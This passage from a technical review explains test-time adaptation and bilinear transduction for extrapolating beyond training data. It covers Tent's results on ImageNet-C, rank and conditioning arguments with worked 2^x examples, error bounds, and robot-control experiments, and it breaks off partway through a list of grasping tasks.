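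In *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on ImageNet-C by controlling how strongly successive images were correlated. They also measured alignment, which is positive if steps that lower the entropy also tend to lower the true classification loss.

| Correlation | Alignment | Tent's effect on accuracy (points) | Corruption types improved |
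|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Moderate | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Strong | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

In these tests, adaptation succeeded when the alignment was positive and collapsed when it was negative. The size of the alignment is less informative across datasets. It was 0.066 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.705 on CIFAR-100-C, yet accuracy rose by about 23 points on the first and 14 on the second. Calculating the alignment also requires the true labels, so a user can't check it directly during deployment.

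#### Changed class proportions and new classes

Some transductive methods leave the network unchanged. They take features from a vision-language model such as CLIP, which matches images to text, and assign all the test images to classes together. Many of these methods assume every class is about equally common. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on batches with only a few classes and on streams of related images. Many lost accuracy, and some collapsed.

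They explain this by how the methods estimate each class. If a batch contains two images that seem to show foxes, a method without any safeguard redefines "fox" from those two images alone. If they are really dogs, later assignments build on the mistake. A safer estimate combines the batch with what the model knew beforehand:

new class average = (n × batch average + k × prior average) / (n + k)

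Here n is the number of images assigned to the class, and k sets how strongly the prior counts. With n = 2 and k = 8, the batch has a weight of 20%. A class with no images keeps its prior average. Huang and colleagues' own method also gives less weight to uncertain images and protects classes that seem absent. It improved on unadapted CLIP by 13.2% across ten imbalanced scenarios on ImageNet.

A prior prevents adaptation from going badly wrong, but it also keeps the adapted model close to the original. If the original model represents a class inaccurately in a new region, a strong prior preserves the error.

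Inputs from classes that were absent in training cause a different problem, because no prediction for them can be right. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Neural Collapse Approximation for Open-World Test-Time Adaptation*, found that the entropy of a model's predictions did not cleanly separate familiar classes from new ones in corrupted images. Lowering entropy for every input forces inputs from new classes into familiar ones and disrupts adaptation for the rest. Their method filters out inputs whose features are far from every known class, then adapts to the remaining inputs.

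### How long does recovery take?

Zhou and colleagues also developed a theory of how quickly a model can adapt. They define recovery complexity as the number of batches after a shift until the model's excess risk stays below a target ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ at each later step. They assume that alignment is at least α, apart from a systematic mismatch ζ between the adaptation loss and the true loss. If ζ is zero, any method that learns only from noisy gradients of the adaptation loss needs a number of batches at least proportional to

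C / (B α² ε)

B is the batch size, and C is 1 for independent inputs and larger for correlated ones. A simple gradient method achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor, so more sophisticated updates can't do much better without more information.

In a simulation with 16 inputs per batch, recovery took 19 batches when α was 0.2 and 77 when it was 0.1. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 4 had a similar effect, with recovery taking 82 batches. Correlation between inputs makes each batch less informative, because a batch of B inputs is worth only B/C independent ones. Here C = 1 + 4√r/(1 − √r), where r is between 0 and 1 and is higher if the dependence between inputs fades more slowly. If r = 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 100 is worth 20 independent inputs.

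More batches don't remove the mismatch ζ, so if ζ is too large for the chosen ε and δ, the guarantee fails. Excess risk here only compares the model with the nearby model that minimizes the adaptation loss, which under Tent is the one whose predictions have the lowest entropy. A model can therefore recover fully by this measure and still be inaccurate if low entropy is a poor guide to the right labels.

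Adaptation also takes computing time, which most tests don't account for. In *Tempora*, Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) evaluated nine methods on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions under 16 time constraints, including hard deadlines, users who lose patience and limits on total computing time. The method that most often performed best without time limits was beaten in 211 of the 240 combinations of corruption and time constraint, and no other method was consistently best.

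If batches arrive at a fixed rate, a slow method misses some of them. Its accuracy over all batches is the share it processes times its accuracy on those. A standard network without adaptation is 18% accurate on ImageNet-C, so an adaptive method that can process only half the batches must be more than 36% accurate on that half to do better.

### Predicting numbers instead of classes

Most of this evidence concerns classification. Tent lowers the entropy of a model's class probabilities, so it can't be applied to a typical regression model, which outputs a single number, such as a distance. Training the regression model on its own predictions as pseudo-labels doesn't help either, because it already fits them exactly.

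Some methods instead align the features of the test inputs with those of the training inputs. Adachi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *Test-time Adaptation for Regression by Subspace Alignment*, found that the simple alignment used for classifiers either didn't help in regression or made predictions worse. Regression features vary mainly in a few directions, and many of the others hardly affect the output. Their method therefore aligns the features only along the important directions. *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression* (2026) extends this approach and reports consistent improvements over strong baselines, especially under severe shifts. It also says that progress in image regression has been limited compared with classification.

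Alignment suits problems such as estimating age from a blurred photograph, because blur doesn't change anyone's age. It is much less suitable for predicting values outside the training range. If a network's last layer is linear, its average prediction depends only on its average features, so making those features match the training average makes the average prediction match too. Suppose the training objects slid 15 centimetres on average, and a batch of heavier ones slides 4. After full alignment, the model still predicts an average of 15 for the heavier batch, because alignment has removed the difference it was supposed to predict.

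Forecasting doesn't necessarily require numerical extrapolation, because later values, like the heights of next year's tides, may still lie within the training support. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) adapts a model's normalization parameters to changing data, including data from financial markets. It trains the model to match a slowly changing copy of itself and penalizes large changes from day to day. This can help a model keep up with new conditions.

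The same caution applies to "radar echo extrapolation", predicting the next radar images of rain from the latest ones. *REE-TTT* (Di, Piao and colleagues, 2026) builds test-time training into such a model. Before forecasting from a sequence of radar images, the model updates part of its network by training it to reconstruct one learned representation of the sequence from another. This requires no future images. During ordinary training, the network learns which representations make this reconstruction useful for forecasting.

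Di and colleagues trained the model on data from Beijing and tested it on heavy rain in Hangzhou, without any local training. They report that its forecasts were substantially more accurate than those of leading models that don't adapt. Hangzhou is a different region, and intense rain is more common in its data. But the Beijing data include two historic torrential storms, so the test doesn't show that the model can predict rain heavier than any in its training data. A direct test would be to train the model without the heaviest storms and then have it predict them.

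## How can a prediction be built from a training example and a difference?

Test-time adaptation can undo a change in how familiar things look, but it can't predict how far an unfamiliar 45-gram object slides. Anchor-based prediction addresses that problem by starting from a stored training example, called the anchor. This makes it "transductive" in the borrowed sense. The main method is bilinear transduction, which Netanyahu and colleagues introduced in 2023.

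### From a new input to a new combination

Let h be the function to learn, x the new input, x′ the anchor and Δx = x − x′ the difference. Since x = x′ + Δx, we can rewrite h as a function of two arguments:

h(x) = h̄(Δx, x′), where h̄(Δx, x′) = h(x′ + Δx)

Rewriting an input as an anchor plus a difference adds no information, but it can turn an unfamiliar input into a new combination of familiar parts. If the training objects weigh 20 to 40 grams, the anchors span that range and the differences between them run from −20 to 20 grams. A 45-gram object is out of support, but it can be rewritten as an out-of-combination pair, such as a 38-gram anchor and a 7-gram difference. The 7-gram difference occurs in training, for example between objects of 23 and 30 grams. The 38-gram anchor also occurs, but only with differences from −18 to 2 grams, because a larger difference would give a mass above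 40 grams.

This works only if the anchor and the new object differ by no more than training objects differ from each other. A 22-gram anchor is too light for the 45-gram object because the difference is 23 grams, more than between any two training objects. Any training object of at least 25 grams would work as the anchor, but none is heavy enough for a 65-gram object.

The conversion doesn't produce a prediction by itself. The learner also needs an assumption about how anchors and differences combine.

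### A worked example

Suppose a learner knows the values of 2^x at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which are 1, 2, 4 and 8, and has to predict the value at x = 5. It uses anchor 2 and difference 3. The table shows the label that each anchor and positive difference lead to, with dashes for other combinations that go beyond x = 3:

| | Anchor 0 | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | – |
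| Difference 2 | 4 | 8 | – | – |
| Difference 3 | 8 | – | ? | – |

Assume that the table has rank one, meaning that every entry is a single product, f(Δx) · g(x′). Moving from difference 1 to difference 3 then multiplies the label by the same factor at every anchor. At anchor 0 the label rises from 2 to 8, so the factor is 4. At anchor 2, difference 1 leads to 8, so difference 3 must lead to 32:

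h(5) = h(3) · h(3) / h(1) = 8 · 8 / 2 = 32

This is correct, although the learner never used the formula 2^x.

The same rule fails for x², whose values at the four training points are 0, 1, 4 and 9. It gives 9 · 9 / 1 = 81, but the true value is 25. The rule fails because x² does not have rank one. The training labels already show this, since moving from difference 1 to difference 2 multiplies the label by 4 at anchor 0 but by only 2.25 at anchor 1.

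However, a good fit to the training labels doesn't prove that the assumed rank is right. A cubic also takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 at the four training points, but it equals 26 at x = 5. The learner predicts 32 rather than 26 only because it assumes rank one, which rules out the rank-four cubic.

The square function has rank three, because it expands into three products:

(x′ + Δx)² = 1 · x′² + 2Δx · x′ + Δx² · 1

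A learner can predict it correctly by assuming rank three, but needs more data. The general rule divides the table into four blocks. M₁₁ contains known combinations of some anchors and differences, M₂₁ combines the same anchors with the wanted difference, and M₁₂ combines the wanted anchor with the same differences as M₁₁. The missing block is then

M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁺ M₁₂

where M₁₁⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization of the inverse matrix. In the 2^x example each block is a single number, and the formula gives 8 · ½ · 8. For x² with training points from 0 to 5, a three-by-three block M₁₁ gives 36 at x = 6, which is correct.

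The formula requires M₁₁ to have the same rank as the whole table. *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (2023) also treats unseen combinations as missing entries in a matrix. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang point out there that assuming a bilinear form is not enough to fill in those entries. If it were, one known entry would determine an entire matrix.

Mathematicians have long known which functions of a sum split into finitely many products. According to *Perturbations of Cauchy differences* (2026), they are the exponential polynomials, which are sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials. Straight lines belong to this family, with rank two, and so do sine waves:

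sin(x′ + Δx) = cos Δx · sin x′ + sin Δx · cos x′

A finite rank doesn't guarantee accurate predictions in practice. In tests by Netanyahu and colleagues, the learned version of the method predicted periodic functions well but did much worse on a degree-eight polynomial, which has rank nine.

### Learning the two factors

The block formula needs a table of exact values, which real data rarely provide. Netanyahu and colleagues instead train two neural networks, f for the difference and g for the anchor. Each outputs p numbers, and the prediction is the inner product of the two lists:

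h̄(Δx, x′) = ⟨f(Δx), g(x′)⟩ = f₁(Δx) g₁(x′) + … + f_p(Δx) g_p(x′)

This predictor is bilinear. The networks f and g can be as complicated as any others, but the predictor's rank cannot exceed p, which was 32 in the team's grasping and robot-control experiments. If the label has several components, such as the coordinates of a point, each has its own f and g.

During training, the model predicts each label yᵢ from every other training example xⱼ in turn. It minimizes

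L = Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} ℓ(⟨f(xᵢ − xⱼ), g(xⱼ)⟩, yᵢ)

where ℓ is an ordinary loss, such as the squared error. Four examples give 12 ordered pairs and 1,000 examples give 999,000, so in practice the algorithm samples pairs at random. The pairs add no new labels. They only make the model explain each label in many ways.

Neither network takes the anchor's label as an input, so g must learn to compute its output from the anchor's position. In the 2^x example, g(x′) could equal the anchor's label, 2^x′, and f(Δx) could equal the factor 2^Δx.

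### Choosing an anchor

After training, f and g stay fixed. For each new input x_test, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference x_test − xᵢ for every training input xᵢ.
2. Keep the training inputs for which this difference lies within a distance ρ of some difference between two training inputs.
3. Pick one of them at random as the anchor, and predict ⟨f(x_test − xᵢ), g(xᵢ)⟩.

The user sets ρ. When predicting where a robot should grasp an object, Netanyahu and colleagues made ρ as small as possible, so they chose the anchor whose difference best matched a training difference. *Known Unknowns* (2025), which applies the method to materials and molecules, uses the same rule. For robot-control tasks, Netanyahu and colleagues allowed looser matches.

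The best anchor may not be the training example nearest to the new input. Suppose two training objects are 3 centimetres wide and weigh 20 and 30 grams, and a third is 4 centimetres wide and weighs 41 grams. A new object is 3 centimetres wide and weighs 40 grams. The 41-gram object is nearest, but it differs from the new object by 1 gram and 1 centimetre, and no two training objects differ in that way. The 30-gram object is a better anchor because it is as wide as the new object and 10 grams lighter, which is also how the 20-gram object differs from the 30-gram one.

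A poorly chosen anchor can make predictions worse than using no anchor. Ousherovitch and Wang tested a related method on polynomials of degree nine. The squared error was 0.73 with the standard anchor search and 4.67 with random anchors, compared with 1.38 for an inductive model, which uses no anchor.

An anchor may be a poor basis for a prediction even when its difference from the test point is familiar. A model that predicts how to grasp a mug by comparing it with a teapot needs a more complicated rule than one that compares mugs only with mugs, and that rule may not have a low rank. Netanyahu and colleagues therefore propose a weighted version, with a second bilinear function that scores each pair of difference and anchor. The score determines how much the pair counts in the training loss and how likely the algorithm is to choose that anchor at test time.

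They tested this version on bottles, mugs and teapots with unfamiliar positions, rotations and sizes. The average error in the predicted grasping point was 0.068 when the model compared all kinds of object with one another, and 0.024 when it used learned weights. Learning the weights required 600 labelled pairs, half of them suitable for comparison and half not. In *Bilinear Flow Policy* (2026), Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues later trained a robot to select anchors without such labels, by favouring anchors that gave low errors on held-out demonstrations.

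### Why not use an ordinary network?

An ordinary network can also take the difference and the anchor as inputs, but nothing constrains it to fill in the missing combinations correctly. It could add the two inputs to recover x and then behave like any inductive model of h(x), with equally arbitrary predictions outside the training range. Or it could fit every known entry in the 2^x table and output any number for the missing one.

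Netanyahu and colleagues tested such a network on a simulated robot that had to push an object to goals outside the training region. Across several network sizes, the object ended an average of 0.159 units from the goal, compared with 0.258 for an ordinary network without anchors and 0.020 for the bilinear predictor. When they fixed the network size and averaged over three training runs, the distances were 0.337, 0.355 and 0.022, in the same order. In both comparisons, most of the improvement over the ordinary network came from the product form.

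The product form restricts the predictions only if p is small compared with the table. A table with four anchors has a rank of at most four, so a bilinear predictor with p = 4 could also put any number in the missing cell. Netanyahu and colleagues prove a bound on the test error, but only for cases where the true function has a suitably low rank and the training pairs cover enough of the table.

Some researchers use anchors without the product form. *On the Use of Anchoring for Training Vision Models* (2024) trains standard image networks on a reference image and the difference between the input image and that reference. The training encourages the network to make the same prediction for an input whichever reference is used. This may improve predictions on unfamiliar data, but agreement among training references doesn't determine what the network predicts for an unseen combination of reference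 and difference.

### Nearest neighbours and analogies

Nearest-neighbour prediction also uses stored examples, but it copies their labels without correcting for the difference. For 2^x at x = 5, the nearest training point is x = 3, so it predicts 8 instead of 32. Averaging several neighbours doesn't help, because an average can't exceed the largest training label.

Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026) combine the two ideas in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*. Their robots learn from an expert's demonstrations. In each new situation, the method finds the most similar demonstrated situations. For each one, an ordinary network predicts an action from that situation, the expert's action there and the difference from the new situation. The robot uses the average of these predictions. On a simulated hopping robot, copying the action from the nearest situation scored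 712, a standard network trained to imitate the expert scored 2,314, and the new method scored 3,546.

Pfeifer and colleagues also examined six runs in which the standard network failed and their method succeeded. When the two methods' rewards began to diverge, the situation was more unusual than 99% of the training situations, but its difference from its neighbours was not unusual by the same measure. This fits the idea behind the 45-gram example, although the situations were only slightly unfamiliar and the network had no product form to justify larger steps.

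Netanyahu and colleagues also relate their method to analogy. In the 2^x example, going from x = 0 to x = 3 changes the label from 1 to 8, and the learner must predict what the same step does to the label 4 at x = 2. The answer is 11 if the step adds 7, or 32 if it multiplies by 8. A bilinear predictor can represent either rule, since multiplication has rank one and addition, f(Δx) · 1 + 1 · g(x′), has rank two. The learner finds which rule fits from the training pairs, so the user doesn't have to choose one in advance.

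### Differences have to mean something

The user has to supply a representation of the inputs in which the same difference stands for the same kind of change wherever it starts. Raw photographs don't have this property. If a ball moves 5 centimetres to the right, the difference in pixels depends on where the ball was and what is behind it.

Netanyahu and colleagues used the simulators' own coordinates for robot control. For grasping, they reduced each object's cloud of surface points to 12 numbers, which describe its average position and its main directions of variation. An MIT thesis, *Representation Learning for Extrapolation via Bilinear Transduction*, uses neural networks to learn representations for data such as images when no hand-designed ones are available. Jung and colleagues took image features from a fixed network that had been trained on other data. With these features, their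 robots succeeded on 76% of attempts at unfamiliar goals, compared with 45% when the image network learned from the demonstrations alone.

The choice of scale matters even when the input is a single number. Suppose again that sliding distance is proportional to 1/mass² and that a 40-gram object slides 8 centimetres. If the laboratory subtracts masses in grams, no finite number of products reproduces 1/(x′ + Δx)² exactly, though a few can approximate it. If it subtracts the logarithms of the masses, equal differences represent equal ratios, and the function has rank one. Going from 20 to 25 grams raises the mass by 25% and shortens the slide by 36%, from 32 centimetres to 20.5. Going from 36 to 45 grams also raises the mass by 25%, so the slide must again shorten by 36%, from 9.9 centimetres to 6.3, which is correct for a 45-gram object.

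## When does predicting from differences extrapolate, and how far?

In the 2^x example, exact labels and the right rank were enough to fill in the missing value. The networks in bilinear transduction, the main anchor-based method, fit their training data only approximately, so we need to know how large their errors can become in the part of the table without data.

### A table with one missing block

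Give the table a row for each difference and a column for each anchor, and divide both into two groups. For the 45-gram object, with training masses of 20 to 40 grams, one possible division is this:

| | Anchors of 20–33 g | Anchor of 38 g |
|---|---|---|
| Differences of 0–2 g | Known (20–35 g) | Known (38–40 g) |
| Difference of 7 g | Known (27–40 g) | Missing (45 g) |

The top-left block, which we can call the core, shows how the two groups of differences and the two groups of anchors relate to each other. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that small errors in the three known blocks imply a limited error in the missing one, under three conditions:

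- **Coverage.** Training pairs must cover the three known blocks. More exactly, each group has its own distribution, and combining them gives one distribution per block. The distributions of the three known blocks, added together, may give no region more than κ times the probability that the training pairs give it. The test pairs may give no region more than κ times the sum over all four blocks.
- **Low rank.** The true label must be an inner product of p numbers that depend on the difference and p numbers that depend on the anchor. Here p is also the number of outputs of each learned network. No label may be larger than M in absolute value.
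- **Non-degenerate factors.** Within the core, both lists of p numbers must vary in all p directions. The smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[f fᵀ] measures the average squared size of the list f in its weakest direction. Multiplying this eigenvalue by the corresponding one for the anchor's list g gives σ², which must be above zero.

If the training risk, measured by squared error, is at most σ²/(4κ), then

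test risk ≤ κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴) × training risk

The proof weights each entry of the table by the square root of its probability, so that the squared errors in a block add up to the risk on that block. Coverage limits the risk on each known block to κ times the training risk. The true table and the learned one both have rank p, so in both the known blocks determine the missing one through the formula M₂₁M₁₁⁺M₁₂. The pseudoinverse M₁₁⁺ divides by the core's smallest nonzero singular value, so an error of size e in the known blocks can become an error of up to 8eM²/σ² in the missing one. Squaring this gives the term 64M⁴/σ⁴. The limit on training risk keeps errors in the core too small to reduce that singular value to zero.

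In the 2^x table, the learner divided by the core entry, 2, to predict 8 · 8 / 2 = 32. If it takes that entry to be 1.9 or 2.1 instead, it predicts 33.7 or 30.5, so an error of 0.1 in the core entry causes an error of more than 1.5 in the prediction.

### What the bound is worth

Suppose M = 1, σ² = 0.1 and κ = 2. The factor is then 2² × (1 + 64/0.01), or about 25,600. The theorem applies if the training risk is at most 0.0125, but a training risk of 0.0125 guarantees only that the test risk is at most 320, while always predicting zero gives a risk of at most 1. The bound falls below 1 only if the training risk is below about 0.00004, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.6% of the largest label. The theorem thus shows when extrapolation is possible, but its bound is not an estimate of the actual error, which can be far smaller.

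The factor depends heavily on how σ² is defined. Netanyahu and colleagues require each of the two eigenvalues to be at least σ² in their main text, but they use the product of the eigenvalues in their proof. Jung and colleagues, who restate the theorem and extend it to models that generate a distribution of robot actions, also use the product. If each eigenvalue were 0.1, the product would be 0.01 and the factor would be about 2.6 million.

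### Hidden effects and surplus capacity

Simchowitz and colleagues give two small examples in which a learner fits all the known blocks perfectly and still gets the missing one wrong.

In one example, every label in the known blocks is 1, but an extra effect raises the labels in the missing block to 1 + γ². The effect occurs only when the difference and the anchor both come from their second groups. A learner that always predicts 1 has no training error but misses the effect. The laboratory would face this problem if its track sagged under anything heavier than 40 grams. The sagging would not appear in the core, so no method could learn about it from these data.

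In the other example, every label in all four blocks is 1, so the true rank is one, but the learner's networks each output two numbers. The first number is always 1. The second is 0 for inputs from the first group and 1 for inputs from the second group. In each known block, at least one of the second numbers is 0, so the prediction is 1 · 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct. In the missing block, both second numbers are 1, so the prediction is 1 · 1 + 1 · 1 = 2 instead of 1.

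Setting p higher than the target's true rank is the more practical worry, because users rarely know that rank. The theorem covers only learners whose p equals the true rank. If p is larger, the true factors don't span all p dimensions, so σ² is zero. The grasping and robot-control experiments used p = 32, so they would have no guarantee for a target of rank three. If the method works anyway, its training must favour simpler fits for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

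### When the rank is only approximate

Many functions, such as the sliding distance when the laboratory subtracts masses in grams, have only an approximate rank. Earlier theory for tables with a systematically missing block required an exact rank or a sharp drop in strength from one term to the next. Simchowitz and colleagues allow a gradual decline. They write the true function as a sum of possibly infinitely many products, ordered by their strength in the core, and let the strength of the i-th term fall as slowly as C/i^(1+γ), for some γ > 0.

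Simchowitz and colleagues first analyse a learner that fits two networks with r outputs each in a single round of training, as bilinear transduction does. The part of the bound that comes from dropping the weaker terms is proportional to r^(6−2γ). It shrinks as r grows only if γ is above 3, which means the strength of the i-th term must fall faster than 1/i⁴. With γ = 1, doubling r makes this part of the bound 16 times as large. The guarantee also requires that the learned factors are not close to degenerate, which Simchowitz and colleagues can ensure only in a special case.

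Their alternative trains twice:

1. Fit networks with many more outputs than necessary.
2. Use unlabelled pairs from the core to estimate how strong each direction is. Keep only the strongest ones, and make the cut where the strength drops noticeably.
3. Train smaller networks to fit the labelled data and also to agree with the trimmed predictor on the core.

In the example with a surplus second number, that number is always 0 in the core, so step 2 removes it. Given enough data, the approximation error in this method's bound is proportional to r^(−2γ), which shrinks as r grows for every γ above zero. With γ = 1, doubling r now cuts the error to a quarter. The unlabelled pairs come from the core, not the test set, so this isn't batch transduction. But the user has to know roughly where the core lies to draw such pairs.

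### Tests on simple functions

Netanyahu and colleagues tested bilinear transduction on functions of one variable, usually training on inputs from 20 to 40 and testing on inputs up to 10 units beyond that range. All the networks, including the ordinary ones used for comparison, first passed their inputs through sine functions.

The method extrapolated accurately on a pattern that repeats every 9 units and on a sawtooth that rises and falls in straight lines. Ordinary networks fitted the training points of both but failed outside the training range. The method also succeeded on two patterns that are not periodic, one that repeats every 3 units but moves up by 3 each time, and one whose height grows with each repetition. A network with equivariance built in failed on the growing pattern, because no fixed shift of the output turns one repetition into the next.

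The choice of pairs can matter, as it did for a function of two variables made up of square tiles. Each neighbouring tile repeats the central tile's values with the sign of one output reversed. Points exactly one tile apart are simply related, but most other pairs are not, so the method needed learned weights that favour suitable pairs. The researchers initialised these weights using a few examples. A bilinear predictor without anchors, which multiplied a function of one coordinate by a function of the other, did not extrapolate.

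The method did much worse on the degree-eight polynomial, where the training inputs ran from −1 to 1 and the test inputs extended to ±1.6.

Netanyahu and colleagues also tested the growing pattern at points steadily further from the training range. Predictions stayed accurate up to one range-width beyond the edge, then failed. For training masses of 20 to 40 grams, that limit would be 60 grams. They attribute the limit to the lack of suitable anchors beyond it, the same problem as with the 65-gram object.

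### How the core shrinks

A short calculation, which is not from their paper, shows that conditions worsen well before one width. Rescale the training range to run from 0 to 1, and let the test point be 1 + t. Write it as an anchor a₂ plus a difference d₂. Now take any anchor a and any difference d from the core. The two known blocks beside the core must lie within the training range, so

a + d₂ ≤ 1 and a₂ + d ≤ 1

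Adding these, and using a₂ + d₂ = 1 + t, gives

a + d ≤ 1 − t

The core must also lie within the training range, so a + d is always between 0 and 1 − t. The largest anchor plus the largest difference is therefore at most 1 − t, and the smallest anchor plus the smallest difference is at least 0. Subtracting the second sum from the first shows that the lengths of the core's two sides add up to at most 1 − t.

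For the 45-gram object t is 0.25, so the sides add up to at most 15 grams. In the table above they are 13 and 2 grams. An anchor of 32.5 grams would allow a square core with sides of 7.5 grams. The limit on the sum falls to 5 grams at 55 grams and to zero at 60 grams. No choice of anchor raises this limit, because it does not depend on a₂.

A smaller core also means a larger κ. If the training masses are spread evenly, the core contains at most a fraction ((1 − t)/2)² of the training pairs, so κ must be at least 4/(1 − t)². This minimum is 7.1 at 45 grams, 16 at 50 and 400 at 58. The value of 2 in the earlier example was therefore optimistic for this kind of problem. With κ = 7.1 and the other numbers unchanged, the factor in the bound rises from 25,600 to more than 320,000.

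The experiments went better than this calculation suggests. Predictions for the growing pattern stayed accurate across the whole width, although the core shrinks to nothing by the end of it. For the pattern that repeats every 9 units, the sides of the core add up to at most 10 at the test input of 50, so the core can't contain a full repetition in both directions. The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so something else must have helped. The sine functions at the input may have, because they make it easy for a network to treat two differences as equivalent when they are a whole number of repetitions apart.

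The width also depends on how the user measures differences. On a logarithmic scale, the range from 20 to 40 grams spans one doubling, and one more doubling reaches 80 grams, compared with 60 on a linear scale. Taking logarithms, which gave the sliding distance rank one, therefore also lets the method extrapolate further.

### Why did the polynomial fail?

Rank, taken literally, doesn't explain why Netanyahu and colleagues' method succeeded on periodic functions but failed on the polynomial. They argue that periodic functions have symmetries that produce a low-rank table. But the polynomial's rank is only nine, while the sawtooth, which is periodic, has infinite rank. This follows from the theorem in *Perturbations of Cauchy differences*, because a function with corners isn't an exponential polynomial.

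The explanation works better for approximate rank, because a single sine wave, which needs two products, accounts for 98.6% of the sawtooth's variation. The remaining waves decline in strength as 1/i², which corresponds to γ = 1 in the theory of gradual decline. Only the two-stage guarantee covers γ = 1, but the method handled the sawtooth with ordinary single-stage training.

Conditioning may explain what approximate rank doesn't, which is why a polynomial of rank nine is hard for a network with enough outputs. Conditioning describes how much errors in the known blocks grow when they are used to compute the missing one. Over a short interval, any smooth curve looks almost straight, so the higher powers in a polynomial are hard to tell apart. As the core shrinks, its smallest singular value becomes very small, and the formula for the missing block divides by that value.

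We can calculate the effect for equally spaced points. A function of rank r needs at least 2r points before the block formula can predict the next one. Suppose each known label may be off by a small amount e. To a first approximation, the largest possible errors in the next value are then as follows:

| Function | Rank | Points needed | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern that repeats every 3 points | 3 | 6 | 3e |
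| x² | 3 | 6 | 63e |
| Polynomial of degree eight | 9 | 18 | About 262,000e |

The repeating pattern and x² have the same rank, but the formula magnifies errors 21 times as much for x². For any polynomial of rank r, it can multiply the fitting error by 2^(2r) − 1. With a polynomial of degree eight, a fitting error of 0.0001, too small to see on a graph, could become an error of 26. The error is this large partly because the learner doesn't know that the function is a polynomial. A learner that knew the degree could draw the curve through the last nine points, and its largest error would be 511e.

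This remains a candidate explanation, because a trained network does not apply the block formula and its errors need not be the worst possible. Distance from the data is an unlikely cause, since the polynomial's test points were at most 0.3 widths beyond the edge, compared with 0.5 for the functions the method predicted successfully. The sine functions at the input could also matter, because they suit repeating patterns better than polynomials. So could the range of the polynomial's labels, which stay between about −0.1 and 0.62 for training inputs but reach 2.6 at an input of 1.6 and −3.0 at −1.6. The evidence comes from one randomly chosen polynomial. Repeating the test with degrees one to eight, and setting p to the true rank each time, would help separate the explanations. If conditioning is the cause, accuracy should fall steadily as the degree rises.

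Rank may become a problem when the effect of a difference depends on the anchor. *The coordinate dependence of numerical rank* (2026) gives the rank of a polynomial of degree m as the binomial coefficient (q + m choose m), where q is the number of separate terms in this dependence. For degree eight, going from one term to two raises the rank from 9 to 45.

### Could a learner go further in steps?

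A learner might get past the one-width limit by using its own predictions as training examples. After it predicted the slides of objects up to 50 grams, its examples would cover 20 to 50 grams. For a 55-gram object, the sides of the core could then add up to 25 grams instead of 5, but part of the table would be predictions.

With exact labels and the right rank, this can continue indefinitely. The values of 2^x at 0 to 3 give the value at 4, which helps to give the value at 5, and so on. With imperfect labels, the outcome depends on the function. Suppose a learner knows the exact rule that links each value to the ones before it, but the last known label is off by 0.1. Ten steps later, the error is as follows:

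| Function | Rule for the next value | Error after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | Copy the value one repetition earlier | At most 0.1 |
| 2^x | Double the last value | 102, the same share of the value as before |
| x² | Combine the last three values | 6.6 |
| Polynomial of degree eight | Combine the last nine values | About 4,400 |

In practice the learner must also estimate the rule. If it learns to multiply by 2.02 instead of 2, its predictions are 10% too high after ten steps and twice the true value after 70. In the worst case the theorem allows, each step could multiply the squared error by 25,600. Gradual self-training, which follows a drifting scale by relabelling each week's readings, has two advantages over a chain of predictions like this. Each step brings real new inputs, and a correct class label passes no error on to the next step. In the chain, each predicted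 distance is almost always slightly wrong, and no new measurement corrects it.

Chaining also can't overcome the limits on what the data determine. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, studied a learner that knows only that a function is very smooth (analytic) and bounded in a region around the training range. Its labels come from equally spaced inputs and may each be off by up to ε. Just outside the range, the best achievable error is roughly proportional to ε. Further out it is proportional to a power ε^α, where α falls from 1 at the edge to 0 at a distance that depends on how smooth the function is. If the training range runs from −1 to 1, then at a point x beyond it

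α = 1 − log(x + √(x² − 1)) / log ρ

The number ρ is larger for functions that stay well behaved further from the training range. Demanet and Townsend prove that no procedure, linear or nonlinear, can do asymptotically better in the worst case, and this includes a chain of predictions. Extra samples beyond a certain number don't help unless the errors are random and average out.

For a sliding distance proportional to 1/mass², the formula breaks down at 0 grams, which makes ρ about 5.8. Suppose the laboratory measures distances to one part in a million. Leaving out constant factors, α is 0.45 at 45 grams, which allows an error of about 0.2% of the function's overall size. At 55 grams, α is 0.11 and the allowed error rises to about 20%. If the laboratory knows that the distance is proportional to some power of the mass, it can do much better, because its measurements between 20 and 40 grams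 determine the only two unknown numbers.

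## Does predicting from differences work in robot control?

The bounds for anchor-based prediction are too loose to show how well it works in practice, so the evidence for it comes mostly from experiments, many of them with robots. A robot's controller, called a policy, maps the current situation to an action. In imitation learning, the policy is learned from an expert's recorded demonstrations. In most of the tests below, the demonstrated goals lie in one region and the test goals in another. Control is harder than ordinary prediction in that each action changes the next input, so small errors can carry the robot into situations that no demonstration covers.

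None of the methods in this section uses a batch of unlabelled test inputs, so they are transductive only in the borrowed sense.

### Grasping, pushing and striking in simulation

The 2023 paper that introduced bilinear transduction included the first tests in robot control. The method picks a demonstration whose goal differs from the new goal much as training goals differ from each other. At each step, the policy uses the robot's state at the same step of that demonstration as its anchor to predict the next action.

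Netanyahu and colleagues used five tasks:

- **Grasping.** The model predicts where to grasp a bottle, mug or teapot. Training objects were rotated by up to 216 degrees and were 0.7 to 1.3 times their normal size. Test objects were rotated further, were 1.3 to 1.6 times normal size and stood in new positions.
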